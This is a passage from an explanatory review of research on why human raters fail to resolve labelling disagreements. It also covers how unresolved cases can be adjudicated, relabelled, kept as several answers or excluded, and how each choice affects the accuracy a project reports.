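| All blame contradictory evidence, instead of none | −1.48 | 0.23 | 41% | 16–71% |
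| Members write equal amounts, instead of one writing almost everything | −1.49 | 0.23 | 40% | 15–72% |
| The group starts split 2–1 instead of 1–1 | −0.67 | 0.51 | 61% | 45–75% |
| The case is about sarcasm instead of a relation | 0.61 | 1.84 | 85% | 73–92% |

The ranges are too wide to rank the first four factors. The regression also relies on the ten most disputed cases in each task. Up to 16 groups discussed each case, so the 308 discussions cover far fewer distinct disputes. And the researchers chose factors by trying combinations and keeping the ones that fit best, which tends to exaggerate the effects of the factors kept.

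A more basic problem is that raters named the causes after the discussion. Someone who has just watched two people refuse to change their minds may call the case subjective for that reason. The results therefore describe well how failed discussions look to participants, but an organiser can't use them directly to decide which cases to discuss. For that, the researchers would have had to check cases for these causes before discussion and test whether they predicted which cases stayed unresolved.

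The result about equal participation could have a similar explanation. A rater who is convinced early has little left to write, while raters who keep disagreeing continue to reply to each other. The unresolved dispute may therefore cause the equal participation, rather than the other way around, and if so, making participation less equal would not help raters agree.

Schaekermann and colleagues found it surprising that groups split 2–1 agreed less often than pairs, and suggest that three people find it harder to coordinate. But trios would do worse even without this problem. Suppose every member switches labels with the same probability s, regardless of what the others do. A pair agrees if exactly one member switches, which has a probability of 2s(1 − s). A trio agrees if the dissenter switches and the other two stay, or if the other two switch and the dissenter stays. The probability of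 this is

s(1 − s)² + s²(1 − s) = s(1 − s),

which is exactly half the figure for a pair. If s is 30%, pairs agree 42% of the time and trios 21%. This would multiply the odds by 0.37, a larger penalty than the 0.51 in the experiment. Real raters do respond to one another, but the calculation shows that a lower rate of agreement in trios needn't mean that their discussions were worse.

Cases in the two tasks look about equally easy to resolve, even though raters started out more divided about sarcasm. The sarcasm task wasn't significantly harder in the regression, and its coefficient of 0.61 suggests it was easier when raters blamed the same causes to the same extent. But raters in the sarcasm task blamed fuzzy definitions and contradictory evidence more often, by 15 and 12 percentage points. Based on the regression, these differences would lower the log odds of resolution by 0.15 × 1.45 +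 0.12 × 1.48, or about 0.40. That leaves 0.21, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

A review can be hard to classify because a reader missed the joke. One rater realized only on rereading that a whole review was a joke. Raters also dispute how to apply the rules in tasks that have official ones. In their comments, raters attributed agreement to someone pointing out examples, overlooked words and false assumptions. They attributed failure to agree to different understandings of sarcasm and to group members who replied with a single word.

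### Whether discussion made the answers more correct

Schaekermann and colleagues measured correctness on the 25 sentences with ground truth. They also recruited two comparison groups that did not discuss their cases. In one, 24 raters looked at their cases again. In the other, 26 raters saw how their group members had voted and then reconsidered.

The researchers gave each rater an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a rater's yes answers that are right. Recall is the share of sentences expressing the relation that the rater labels yes. The formula is

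F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Raters who discussed their cases scored significantly higher than raters in either comparison group, and higher than raters' original answers had. Looking at a case again and seeing the votes made no significant difference. Many studies of deliberation lack this comparison, which is the right one for isolating the effect of reasons.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers left out answers that raters had changed to "irresolvable". Suppose a rater judges ten sentences, of which four express the relation. She answers yes to those four and to two others. Her precision is 4/6 and her recall is 4/4, so her F1 score is 0.8. After the discussion, she is unsure about the two wrong answers and changes them to "irresolvable". They drop out of the calculation, and her score rises to 1.0, although she hasn't corrected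 either one.

Doubting a wrong answer is still an improvement, but if the project needs a label for every sentence, someone else must decide the two that the rater left unresolved. A fuller analysis would report how many wrong answers became right, how many right answers became wrong, and how many of each became "irresolvable".

The samples were also small, with only 119 individual scores in the statistical test. Each rater labelled ten of the 40 sentences, so if the system spread the sentences evenly, an individual score depends on about six with a known answer, and one changed label could move it a lot. Caution is also warranted because Khadar and colleagues' count of individual labels, which included undiscussed ones, rose by only 1.7 percentage points. Together with the results from MicroTalk and Cicero, the experiment makes it likely that exchanging reasons corrects some relation labels,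 but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many.

Schaekermann and colleagues also looked for signs that a group had agreed on the right label. Groups did better when more members blamed missing context and worse when more members thought the case needed expertise. The first result fits the rules, since a rater who notices what a sentence leaves out is close to seeing that the answer is no. The estimated odds of a correct resolution were about 18 times as high when everyone blamed missing context as when nobody did, but the 95% range runs from 1.1 to almost 300, so the estimate shows little beyond the direction of the effect.

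### Why the test for groupthink fails

The researchers conclude that their method discouraged groupthink, in which members blindly follow the majority. Among 136 groups that started with a 2–1 split, they compared how many ended with everyone adopting the majority's label with how many stayed unresolved or ended with everyone adopting the dissenter's label. The two numbers didn't differ significantly (p = 0.44).

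A non-significant difference doesn't show that the two outcomes were equally likely. The test result corresponds to a split of 73 to 63, but readers can't tell from it which outcome was more common. Depending on which it was, the true share of groups that adopt the majority's label could plausibly be as low as 38% or as high as 62%. The test also covers only 136 of the 206 groups that started with a 2–1 split, and the researchers don't explain why the other 70 are missing.

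Even an exact tie wouldn't settle the matter, because there is no reason why groups without groupthink should side with the majority half the time. Here are two invented sets of 100 groups:

| | Dissenters persuaded by good reasons | Dissenters who only gave in | Groups that adopted the majority's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerable groupthink | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| No groupthink | 70 | 0 | 70 |

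Only the first set would pass the test. The experiment does show that roughly half the lone dissenters switched to the majority's view, but not why. To find out, the researchers could have checked whether dissenters switched as often when the majority was wrong as when it was right. They could also have counted how many switched after seeing only the votes, since those raters had been given no reasons that could persuade them.

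### Experts reading sleep recordings

Crowdworkers may fail to agree because they are new to the task or don't care much about it. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) examined disputes among professionals. The study recruited 36 experts in sleep staging, which means dividing a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity into 30-second windows and classifying each as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three levels of non-REM sleep.

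The researchers first recorded three technologists discussing cases in person. They mostly talked about the official rules, but they also joked about one another's grading style and sometimes favoured the most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert. Some disputes ended without argument once somebody changed the display settings. For the main study, the researchers therefore moved the discussion online, hid everyone's identity and recorded each expert's display settings.

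Each of twelve three-expert panels worked on a different patient's recording. The experts first labelled the whole night alone, then took turns reviewing the disputed windows. On each turn, an expert saw the current labels and any earlier reasons, chose a label again and had to cite at least one of 36 rules to support it. A rule might be, for example, that rapid eye movements, low muscle tone in the chin and a certain pattern of brain waves together indicate REM sleep. The process ended once each expert had taken one turn.

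The experts initially disagreed about 4,543 of the 10,349 windows, or 44%. After the three turns, 1,667 remained unresolved, which is 37% of the disputed windows and 16% of the whole set. Nobody knows how many of the other 2,876 ended with the right label, because the study had no ground truth beyond the experts' own judgments. The experts considered the final recordings more trustworthy than their first attempts.

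The regression in this study predicts whether a window stays *unresolved*, so a multiplier above 1 means that agreement was less likely.

| Factor | Odds of staying unresolved multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Some experts, but not all, filtered the signal by frequency | 2.3 |
| The dominant frequency changed more than usual within the window | 1.7 |
| The signal mixed more frequencies than usual | 0.57 |
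| Some panel members had at least five years' experience and others had less | 1.8 |
| Some members had the main professional credential and others didn't | 0.39 |
| The patient had Parkinson's disease, compared with a healthy patient | 2.5 |
| Some experts, but not all, cited slow brain waves | 167 |
| Some experts, but not all, cited a major body movement | 0.06 |

The result for filters suggests that argument alone may not settle some disputes. An expert who has filtered out part of the signal sees a different picture from a colleague who hasn't, so the two can cite the same rule without finding out why they disagree. Schaekermann and colleagues suggest letting experts switch to one another's display settings. The result for changes within a window also makes sense, because a patient may drift from one stage to another during the 30 seconds, and the experts must still choose a single label.

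Disagreement about slow brain waves has by far the largest multiplier, at 167. The researchers take such results as evidence that disputes about specific features best explain why cases stay unresolved. But part of this is true almost by definition. Slow waves are the hallmark of the deepest non-REM stage, so experts who choose that stage will usually cite them, while those who choose another stage usually won't. Experts who end up with different labels will therefore tend to have cited different features, whatever caused their dispute. An organiser can use the cited features to find which rule to examine, but the large multiplier doesn't mean that slow waves are uniquely hard to discuss.

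The effects of experience, credentials and illness are less certain than the 4,543 disputed windows might suggest, because all the windows in a recording share one patient and one panel. The Parkinson's figure comes from three patients and could reflect three unusually stubborn panels. The correction applied to the DebateBot responses matters even more here, because there are an average of 379 disputed windows per panel. If windows from the same panel have a correlation of only 0.05, the 4,543 windows provide about as much information as 228 independent ones. Factors that vary from window to window, such as the use of filters, are less affected.

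### Psychiatrists who disagreed before any discussion

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), a later study, is relevant to why experts disagree, but not to whether discussion resolves their disagreements. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales and discussing practice examples. Each then worked alone, using eight five-point scales to rate the same 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. They never discussed their differences on those replies.

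Agreement was poor on every scale and lowest for "boundaries", which measures how clearly a reply states the limits of what an AI can offer. Only about 9% of the variation in those ratings reflected differences between the replies. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, while Rater A's scores were spread across 3, 4 and 5.

In an interview afterwards, Rater C said that to earn a high score, a reply had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values and stress that Rater C gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases (96%) where Rater A gave a 4. But Rater C also gave a 2 to 169 of the other 190 replies (89%), so the disagreement came more from different thresholds applied to nearly all the replies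 than from opposite verdicts about individual ones.

Raters can apply different thresholds because a rule is unclear as well as because their values differ. If the instructions had stated whether a reply needs an explicit reminder, all three psychiatrists could have applied the same standard, even if Rater A thought it too strict. They would still disagree about what an AI ought to say, but they would be disagreeing about the rule instead of each of the 360 replies. They might have rejected any common rule, but we can't tell from the study because nobody asked them to try one.

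Missing context also contributed to the disagreement. Rater B said the same reply might suit one patient and harm another, and that raters had to picture the person receiving it: "I might imagine a different person than you do." Describing the user in more detail might have removed some of this disagreement. The psychiatrists also had different priorities. Rater A looked first for possible harm, Rater B asked whether a reply would encourage someone to seek help, and Rater C emphasised the user's culture.

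Jafari and colleagues argue that further discussion wouldn't have resolved the disagreements. The psychiatrists had already had a calibration session, they had different clinical philosophies, and there may be no correct rating. The researchers also worry that longer discussion would produce conformity instead of independent judgment. These are good reasons not to demand a consensus, but they are predictions about a discussion that never took place. The interviews suggest that at least the dispute over boundaries had a specific source that the psychiatrists could have found by talking. Their 90-minute session on practice examples evidently hadn't settled it, since Rater C was surprised by how few replies met the standard.

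### Arguments that nobody finished

Two groups could fail to agree about the sarcastic umbrella review for different reasons. In the first, the raters discover that they define sarcasm differently, find nothing in the instructions to settle it and keep their labels. In the second, one rater writes "obviously sarcastic", another writes "disagree" and the third says nothing of substance before time runs out. Both cases are unresolved, but the second group has barely discussed the review. Five more minutes might be enough for it to agree, whereas another hour would probably not help the first group.

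Research on public discussion suggests that the second kind of failure can be very common. Adams (2013), in *Working Through Disagreement in Deliberative Forums*, studied transcripts of eight public meetings in the United States about immigration, energy and health care, with 140 participants and almost 15 hours of conversation in total. Adams looked for exchanges in which two people took incompatible positions within three comments of each other, and found only 37. Somebody conceded a point in just one of them, which was about whether wind power was feasible. The other 36 did not reach any resolution.

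Most of these disputes ended unresolved before people had run out of arguments. The median exchange lasted six comments, and ten of the 37 had four or fewer. At one meeting, Laura said the country should admit more immigrants. Sarah replied that population growth would cause problems, but also mentioned the taxes immigrants pay. The conversation turned to taxes, and Laura never answered the point about population. In another exchange, about university fees for immigrants, the speakers didn't make clear whether they meant legal or illegal immigrants, and the moderator changed the subject before anyone clarified this.

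Moderators often ended exchanges because they had other topics to cover, including one of the better ones, a 15-comment debate about whether immigrants should have to learn English. Longer exchanges didn't necessarily lead to agreement. The longest ran to 20 comments without a resolution, while the one about wind power was resolved in five comments.

People also softened their criticism. In eight of the 22 policy disagreements, they only proposed an alternative, without directly criticising the other position. This kept the meetings friendly but made it harder to see what the dispute was about.

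These meetings didn't have to produce a decision, so participants had less reason to finish an argument than raters who must submit a label. Adams also treated an exchange as over when the topic changed, so an agreement later in the same meeting wouldn't count. The rate of one in 37 is therefore weak evidence of how often raters would fail to agree. How the disputes ended is more useful, because a rating session can also have a crowded agenda, a vague question or a polite member who never states an objection.

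Wikipedia's editors need decisions, yet they leave many discussions unfinished. When they can't settle a dispute about an article or policy, they can post a "request for comment" inviting other editors to join. An experienced editor who hasn't taken part may then close the discussion with a summary and a decision. *rfc.sql* (Im, 2018) contains data on 7,316 such requests. Im and colleagues had analysed these data along with interviews with ten editors who often close requests.

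According to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, an editor formally closed about 57% of the requests for comment. Roughly another 10% ended informally because nearly everyone agreed. The remaining third went stale, meaning the notice inviting comments disappeared, normally after 30 days, with no recorded outcome.

Some discussions stayed unresolved because the original request was vague or deliberately biased. Zhang (2019), in *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion*, quotes an editor's complaint that a proposal was too vague, and another complaint that the participants' bickering made it hard for newcomers to join. Long quarrels also gave volunteers more to read before they could close a discussion, and there weren't enough volunteers. Other topics were so obscure that hardly anyone outside the dispute was interested.

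A stale request may not be an unresolved case, since participants may have largely agreed without anyone recording it. An editor can also formally close a discussion whose participants still disagree. Im and colleagues measured whether a dispute was formally closed, not whether anyone changed their mind. Their results show that a discussion can fail because nobody is responsible for closing it, which an organiser can fix more easily than a clash of values.

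The studies of raters gave people more reason to engage with one another. In the 2018 experiment, everyone had to comment at least twice on each case, but two one-word replies were enough to meet this requirement, and some groups complained about such replies. A rater who chose "irresolvable" at least made a deliberate judgment about the dispute. Two raters who kept different labels may also have judged it irresolvable, or they may not have read each other's comments.

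The experts in the sleep study could probably have taken many of their disputes further, so we can't assume that all 1,667 unresolved windows are beyond agreement. Each expert had only one turn. If the first expert to review a window kept an unusual label and the next two explained what was wrong with it, the first could not reply or switch. The researchers estimated that the initial labelling and the review would take about three hours in total. An average panel member had to label 862 windows and then review about 379, which leaves less than nine seconds per decision.

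An organiser needs to record how each discussion ended to judge whether more discussion might resolve the case. A time limit, a missing member or an unanswered objection suggests that the raters stopped too early. More discussion is less likely to help if each rater can accurately state the others' reasons and name the point on which they differ.

Giving the same case to new groups is a stronger test, and the 2018 experiment did this with its most disputed cases. If groups with enough time settled a case 75% of the time, the chance of three separate groups all failing to settle it would be 0.25³, or about 1.6%. Three failures would therefore suggest that the difficulty lies in the case or its instructions. If two of the three groups each reach agreement, the organiser should also check that they chose the same label.

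## What to do with unresolved cases

When more discussion is unlikely to help, an organiser still has to decide what to record. They can send the case to an adjudicator, a person or panel that decides cases the first raters couldn't settle. They can also rewrite the rule and label again, keep the different answers, or exclude the case and report the exclusion.

| Option | When it fits | Main risk |
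|---|---|---|
| Adjudicate | The project needs one label, and someone is better placed than the raters to choose it | Users mistake the decision for the truth |
| Rewrite the rule and relabel | Several disputes come from the same gap in the rules, and someone has the authority to fill it | Some labels still follow the old rule |
| Keep the spread of answers | Careful raters disagree for reasons that matter to the people using the data | Slips survive alongside considered opinions |
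| Exclude and report | Nobody can supply the missing information, or the question has no answer | The remaining cases are easier, so accuracy looks better |

An adjudicator could label the umbrella review sarcastic. The project could instead rule that sarcasm requires contempt, record how the three raters split, or leave the review out.

### Sending the case to an adjudicator

In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) used adjudication while building a set of test questions for AI tutors. Each question imitates a student request that could lead the tutor to teach badly, such as by giving away an answer. Undergraduates checked that the questions made scientific sense, and doctoral students checked that each one posed the intended risk. When raters disagreed in these stages, they discussed the question, and if they still disagreed, a senior researcher decided.

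In a third stage, three crowdworkers labelled each question "aligned", "not aligned" or "unsure", and the majority label was used. The senior researcher stepped in only when all three gave different answers, which happened for 152 of 3,600 items, or 4.2%. The crowdworkers voted without discussing the items, so this figure doesn't measure how often discussion fails. It also excludes every 2–1 split.

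The figure is uncertain even as a guide to an adjudicator's workload, because Hazra and colleagues report the number of items inconsistently. In one place they count 3,600 items with three labels each. Elsewhere they state that 24 workers each labelled 150 items, which makes 3,600 labels in total, enough for three labels on only 1,200 items. The senior researcher's share would then be 12.7%.

An adjudicator can decide an unresolved case, but the decision may be wrong. Suppose two raters split on a yes-or-no question, and an adjudicator who is right 80% of the time breaks the tie. If the case is no harder than usual for the adjudicator, the decision has a 20% chance of being wrong. Disputed cases are often harder, so the risk is probably higher.

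### Comparing adjudication designs

Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, used theory and simulations to work out how adjudicators' mistakes affect a trial. The adjudicators decide whether an event, such as a heart attack, happened to each patient. If they make mistakes equally often in the treated and untreated groups, then

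measured difference = true difference × (1 − φ − θ),

where φ is the share of non-events that they record as events and θ is the share of events that they miss. If the treatment really changes the event rate by 20 percentage points and both error rates are 5%, the trial will measure an 18-point change on average. With error rates of 15%, it will measure 14.

Trials often save money by having an assessor at the hospital judge every patient and a central assessor review only the suspected events. The table below applies Kahan and colleagues' formulas to invented error rates, assuming that the two assessors make independent mistakes.

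| Who decides | Non-events recorded as events | Events missed | Measured difference if the true one is 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital assessor | 10% | 10% | 16 |
| Central assessor, all patients | 5% | 5% | 18 |
| Central assessor, suspected events only | 0.5% | 14.5% | 17 |

Reviewing only suspected events removes nearly all the false alarms, but the central assessor never sees the events that hospital assessors missed. Similarly, an adjudicator who checks only comments labelled toxic won't see slurs that the raters overlooked. Kahan and colleagues recommend that hospital assessors refer every patient to the central assessor except those who definitely had no event.

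Extra adjudicators, like extra raters, help only if they make different mistakes. In a simulation with 20% error rates, going from one assessor to three raised the chance of detecting the treatment's effect from 40.1% to 55.9% when the correlation between assessors was 0.10. With a correlation of 0.90, the chance rose only from 39.6% to 39.7%. Kahan and colleagues conclude that more than three assessors are rarely worth the cost.

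They also compare independent votes with a committee that discusses each patient before voting. Under their model, three assessors with 20% error rates and a correlation of 0.5 reach a wrong majority about 18.4% of the time. If discussion raises the correlation to 0.9 and lowers individual error to 19%, the majority is wrong about 18.9% of the time, slightly worse than without discussion. If it raises the correlation by the same amount but lowers individual error to 18%, the majority is wrong about 18.0% of the time, a slight improvement.

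These comparisons depend on error rates that may be unknown. In trials for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, hospital and central assessors disagree on up to 30% of examinations. Hospital assessors tend to rate the disease as more severe, perhaps because they know how ill the patient feels. There is no gold standard to check either group against. When it is unclear which group makes fewer mistakes, Kahan and colleagues suggest a majority vote of one hospital assessor and two central ones.

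### How a panel changes the answer key

A panel's decisions can also change a study's ground truth, which medical researchers often call the reference standard. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. They graded each image alone, then discussed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

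| Grade | Images by majority vote before discussion | Images by consensus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,549 | 1,478 |
| Mild | 69 | 125 |
| Moderate | 141 | 144 |
| Severe | 38 | 50 |
| Most advanced | 16 | 16 |

The consensus differed from the majority vote on 113 of the 1,813 images and was more severe on 97 of them. The majority vote had missed 25 of the 210 images that the panel eventually graded moderate or worse.

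Overlooked details probably explain much of the change. Three other eye doctors graded the same images, and their majority differed from the panel's consensus on 193 of them. A retina specialist who reviewed these differences attributed 69 to missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and 39 to disputes over whether a mark was a flaw in the image, such as dust on the lens. In a discussion, a specialist who notices a microaneurysm can point it out to the others.

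But the study doesn't establish that the consensus was closer to the truth. Krause and colleagues had no independent test of the patients' eyes, and one specialist who tended to overdiagnose could have produced the same shift. The panel also didn't discuss images on which all three had agreed, so any shared mistakes stayed in the answer key. Krause and colleagues suggest comparing several panels, as Pier and colleagues did with grant applications.

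The choice of answer key affected how accurate an AI model appeared. The researchers measured the chance that the model would rate a randomly chosen image with moderate or worse disease above one without it. An early model scored 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the consensus, while an improved model scored 0.986 against both. The measured improvement was therefore 0.034 against the majority vote and 0.044 against the consensus.

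Adjudication took a lot of time, so Krause and colleagues reserved it for the final test images and another 3,737 used to adjust the model. They did not adjudicate the 1.67 million training images.

### Rewriting the rule and relabelling

Looking more closely at the images couldn't settle every dispute, because some specialists were using a different rule from the one in the study's protocol. They referred patients for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, if fatty deposits lay within two disc diameters of the centre, whereas the protocol's limit was one. (The disc is where the optic nerve leaves the eye.) The panel adopted the protocol's rule and reassessed every image that might show the condition, including those on which the specialists had agreed. Correcting only the disputed images would have left some of the others graded by the wider rule.

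The labels on the images used to tune the model kept the two-diameter rule, while those on the final test images followed a one-diameter rule. If the two sets were combined, the same label would have two meanings. A project that changes a rule should record which version each label follows.

A new rule is worth adding when the same dispute keeps recurring. When doctoral students labeled test questions for AI tutors, they most often confused "cognitive" risks, such as doing the student's thinking, with "metacognitive" ones, such as skipping the student's self-check. A tutor that gives away an answer does both. Allowing two labels, or stating which label takes priority, would be faster than sending each of these questions to an adjudicator.

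The wording of the new rule can change the answers. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which raters judged whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. Raters were less willing to say someone had broken the rule than to say the relevant features were present. A project should therefore tell raters what the labels are for, and shouldn't assume it can turn factual labels into verdicts later.

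### Revolt: deciding after the raters have finished

Writing good rules in advance is hard because the organiser doesn't yet know what the unusual cases look like. In *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), crowdworkers find the ambiguous cases and sort them into categories, and the requester, who ordered the labels, decides afterwards how to label each category.

Suppose a requester wants to identify toxic comments but hasn't thought about people who quote slurs. Revolt works like this:

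1. *Vote.* Several workers label each comment without detailed guidelines. If they agree, the label stands.
2. *Explain.* If they disagree, each worker writes a reason. One writes that the comment contains a slur, and another that the writer is criticising somebody else for using it.
3. *Categorize.* The workers read one another's reasons and give the comment a category, such as "quotes a slur to criticise it". Other comments with the same problem go into the same category.
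4. *Decide.* The requester reviews the categories and chooses a label for each one.

The workers only have to describe what makes such comments ambiguous, not agree on whether they are toxic. Describing the ambiguity is easier when the dispute is about a definition. In the Judgment Sieve experiment, by contrast, the raters wrote the guidelines themselves.

Chang and colleagues found that the Revolt labelling system produced high-quality labels without detailed guidelines, but cost more than ordinary crowdsourced labelling. Workers who collaborated produced more accurate labels at a lower cost than workers who used versions of the system without collaboration.

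The requester can recover some of the extra cost by reusing the categories. A moderator might label quoted slurs as not toxic, while a researcher counting how often slurs appear online might want to include them. Both can use the same categories without paying for new labels. If ordinary labelling costs $100 for each set of rules and Revolt costs $250 once (invented prices), Revolt is cheaper from the third set onwards.

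Revolt's later steps run only when workers disagree, so it can miss an ambiguity that they all resolve in the same way. If they all assume that quoted slurs are toxic, the requester may never learn that there was a choice. A badly drawn category can also spread a mistake, because one decision applies to every comment in it. The requester should look at several examples from each category before choosing its label.

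### Keeping several answers or imposing one

Some disagreements remain even when everybody understands the rule. A majority vote then makes the label depend on who happened to rate the case. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, give the example of two sentences that contain the same phrase. Most raters of the first sentence find the phrase offensive, while most raters of the second don't. The dataset then labels the first sentence as hate speech and the second as harmless, although each rater may have been consistent.

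Fleisig and colleagues argue that voting also discards what minorities know, such as a reference that only members of the insulted group recognise. In one case they cite, Venezuelan workers seemed to mislabel images because some Spanish translations of the categories covered slightly different objects from the English words.

A dataset can keep individual raters' answers without becoming less useful. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained language models to predict each rater's label separately, then took the majority of the predictions. Across seven tasks, covering hate speech and six emotions, this worked at least as well as training on majority labels. The spread of the predictions also tracked human disagreement better than standard measures of model uncertainty, which could help a moderator decide which posts need human review.

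However, the researchers scored these models against the majority label. Their result is good evidence that keeping the answers needn't lower accuracy on that measure, but it doesn't show that minority opinions had more influence on the final label. Fleisig and colleagues point out that most research of this kind uses the same measure and that there is no established way to judge a model's single output against several legitimate answers.

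Organisers also need to avoid treating mistakes as opinions. Kraus and Kroll object to keeping every response because even a task that depends on personal beliefs produces some plain mistakes. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including control cases on which nobody could reasonably disagree. A rater who fails these is probably careless, so dissent on other cases deserves more attention when it comes from a rater who passes them.

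The main objection to keeping several answers is that some decisions have to be the same for everyone. A patient's referral shouldn't depend on whether the specialist measures one disc diameter or two, and a website that removes one person's comment should remove an identical comment by someone else in the same circumstances. The two sentences with the same phrase also support this objection, because a written rule about the phrase would have made their labels consistent.

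A rule can be applied consistently and still be a bad rule. If it classifies a community's ordinary slang as abuse, consistent enforcement will repeat the mistake every time. A project can usually keep the raters' individual answers and reasons in the dataset and still apply one published rule when somebody has to act. The people responsible for the rule can then see which raters it overrules and reconsider it. This takes little extra work if the project already collects the answers, although detailed records about raters from small groups can threaten their privacy.

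### How exclusions change reported accuracy

Suppose groups discuss 100 cases with known answers. They resolve 70, 63 of them correctly, and leave 30 unresolved. An adjudicator then decides those 30 and gets 18 right.

| What happens to the 30 cases | Counted as correct | Total | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project drops them | 63 | 70 | 90% |
| The adjudicator decides them, and the project checks the decisions | 81 | 100 | 81% |
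| The adjudicator decides them, and the project assumes the decisions are right | 93 | 100 | 93% |
| The project counts them as errors | 63 | 100 | 63% |

The 90% is how often groups are right when they agree. The 63% is the share of cases for which discussion alone produced a right label. The 81% describes the finished dataset. The 93% is misleading because it depends on the adjudicator being right every time, and none of the adjudicator's decisions were checked.

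Dropping unresolved cases can also make discussion look far better than voting. Suppose a majority vote on the raters' first answers would have been right on 75 of the 100 cases, made up of 61 of the 70 that groups later resolved and 14 of the other 30. On the 70 resolved cases, discussion raised accuracy from 87% to 90%, a gain of 3 percentage points. Comparing that 90% with voting's 75% on all 100 cases would make the gain look like 15 points. The full process, with adjudication, got six more cases right than voting, and four of those came from the adjudicator. The 2018 experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues has a similar weakness, because its scores leave out answers that raters changed to "irresolvable".

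Groups can raise their accuracy on resolved cases by leaving more of the hard ones unresolved. Suppose a group resolves 70 of 100 cases and gets 63 right, an accuracy of 90%. If it had left another 20 hard cases unresolved, including 14 that it got right, its accuracy would have risen to 98% (49 of 50), but half the cases would have had no label. A project should therefore report the share of cases resolved alongside the accuracy on those cases.

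The excluded cases may also differ from the rest in important ways. In the study of eye photographs, graders disagreed more often about images in which the panel found disease serious enough for a referral. Dropping the disputed images would have removed a disproportionate number of the patients the test is meant to find. A project can instead put difficult items in a separate test set, as Kraus and Kroll describe, and report results for both sets.

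If the 30 unresolved cases have right answers that nobody knows, the project can report that accuracy over all 100 cases lies between 63%, if every missing answer would be wrong, and 93%, if every one would be right. It makes no sense to count cases that have no right answer, such as the umbrella review, as errors. The project should leave them out of the accuracy figure and report how many it left out and why.

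Hazra and colleagues give a useful model for reporting unresolved cases. Of 1,500 test questions, 57 passed the undergraduates' check, but the doctoral students thought they missed the intended risk. The senior researcher removed 21 because they did not target that risk, and kept the other 36 with a flag because they could belong to more than one category.
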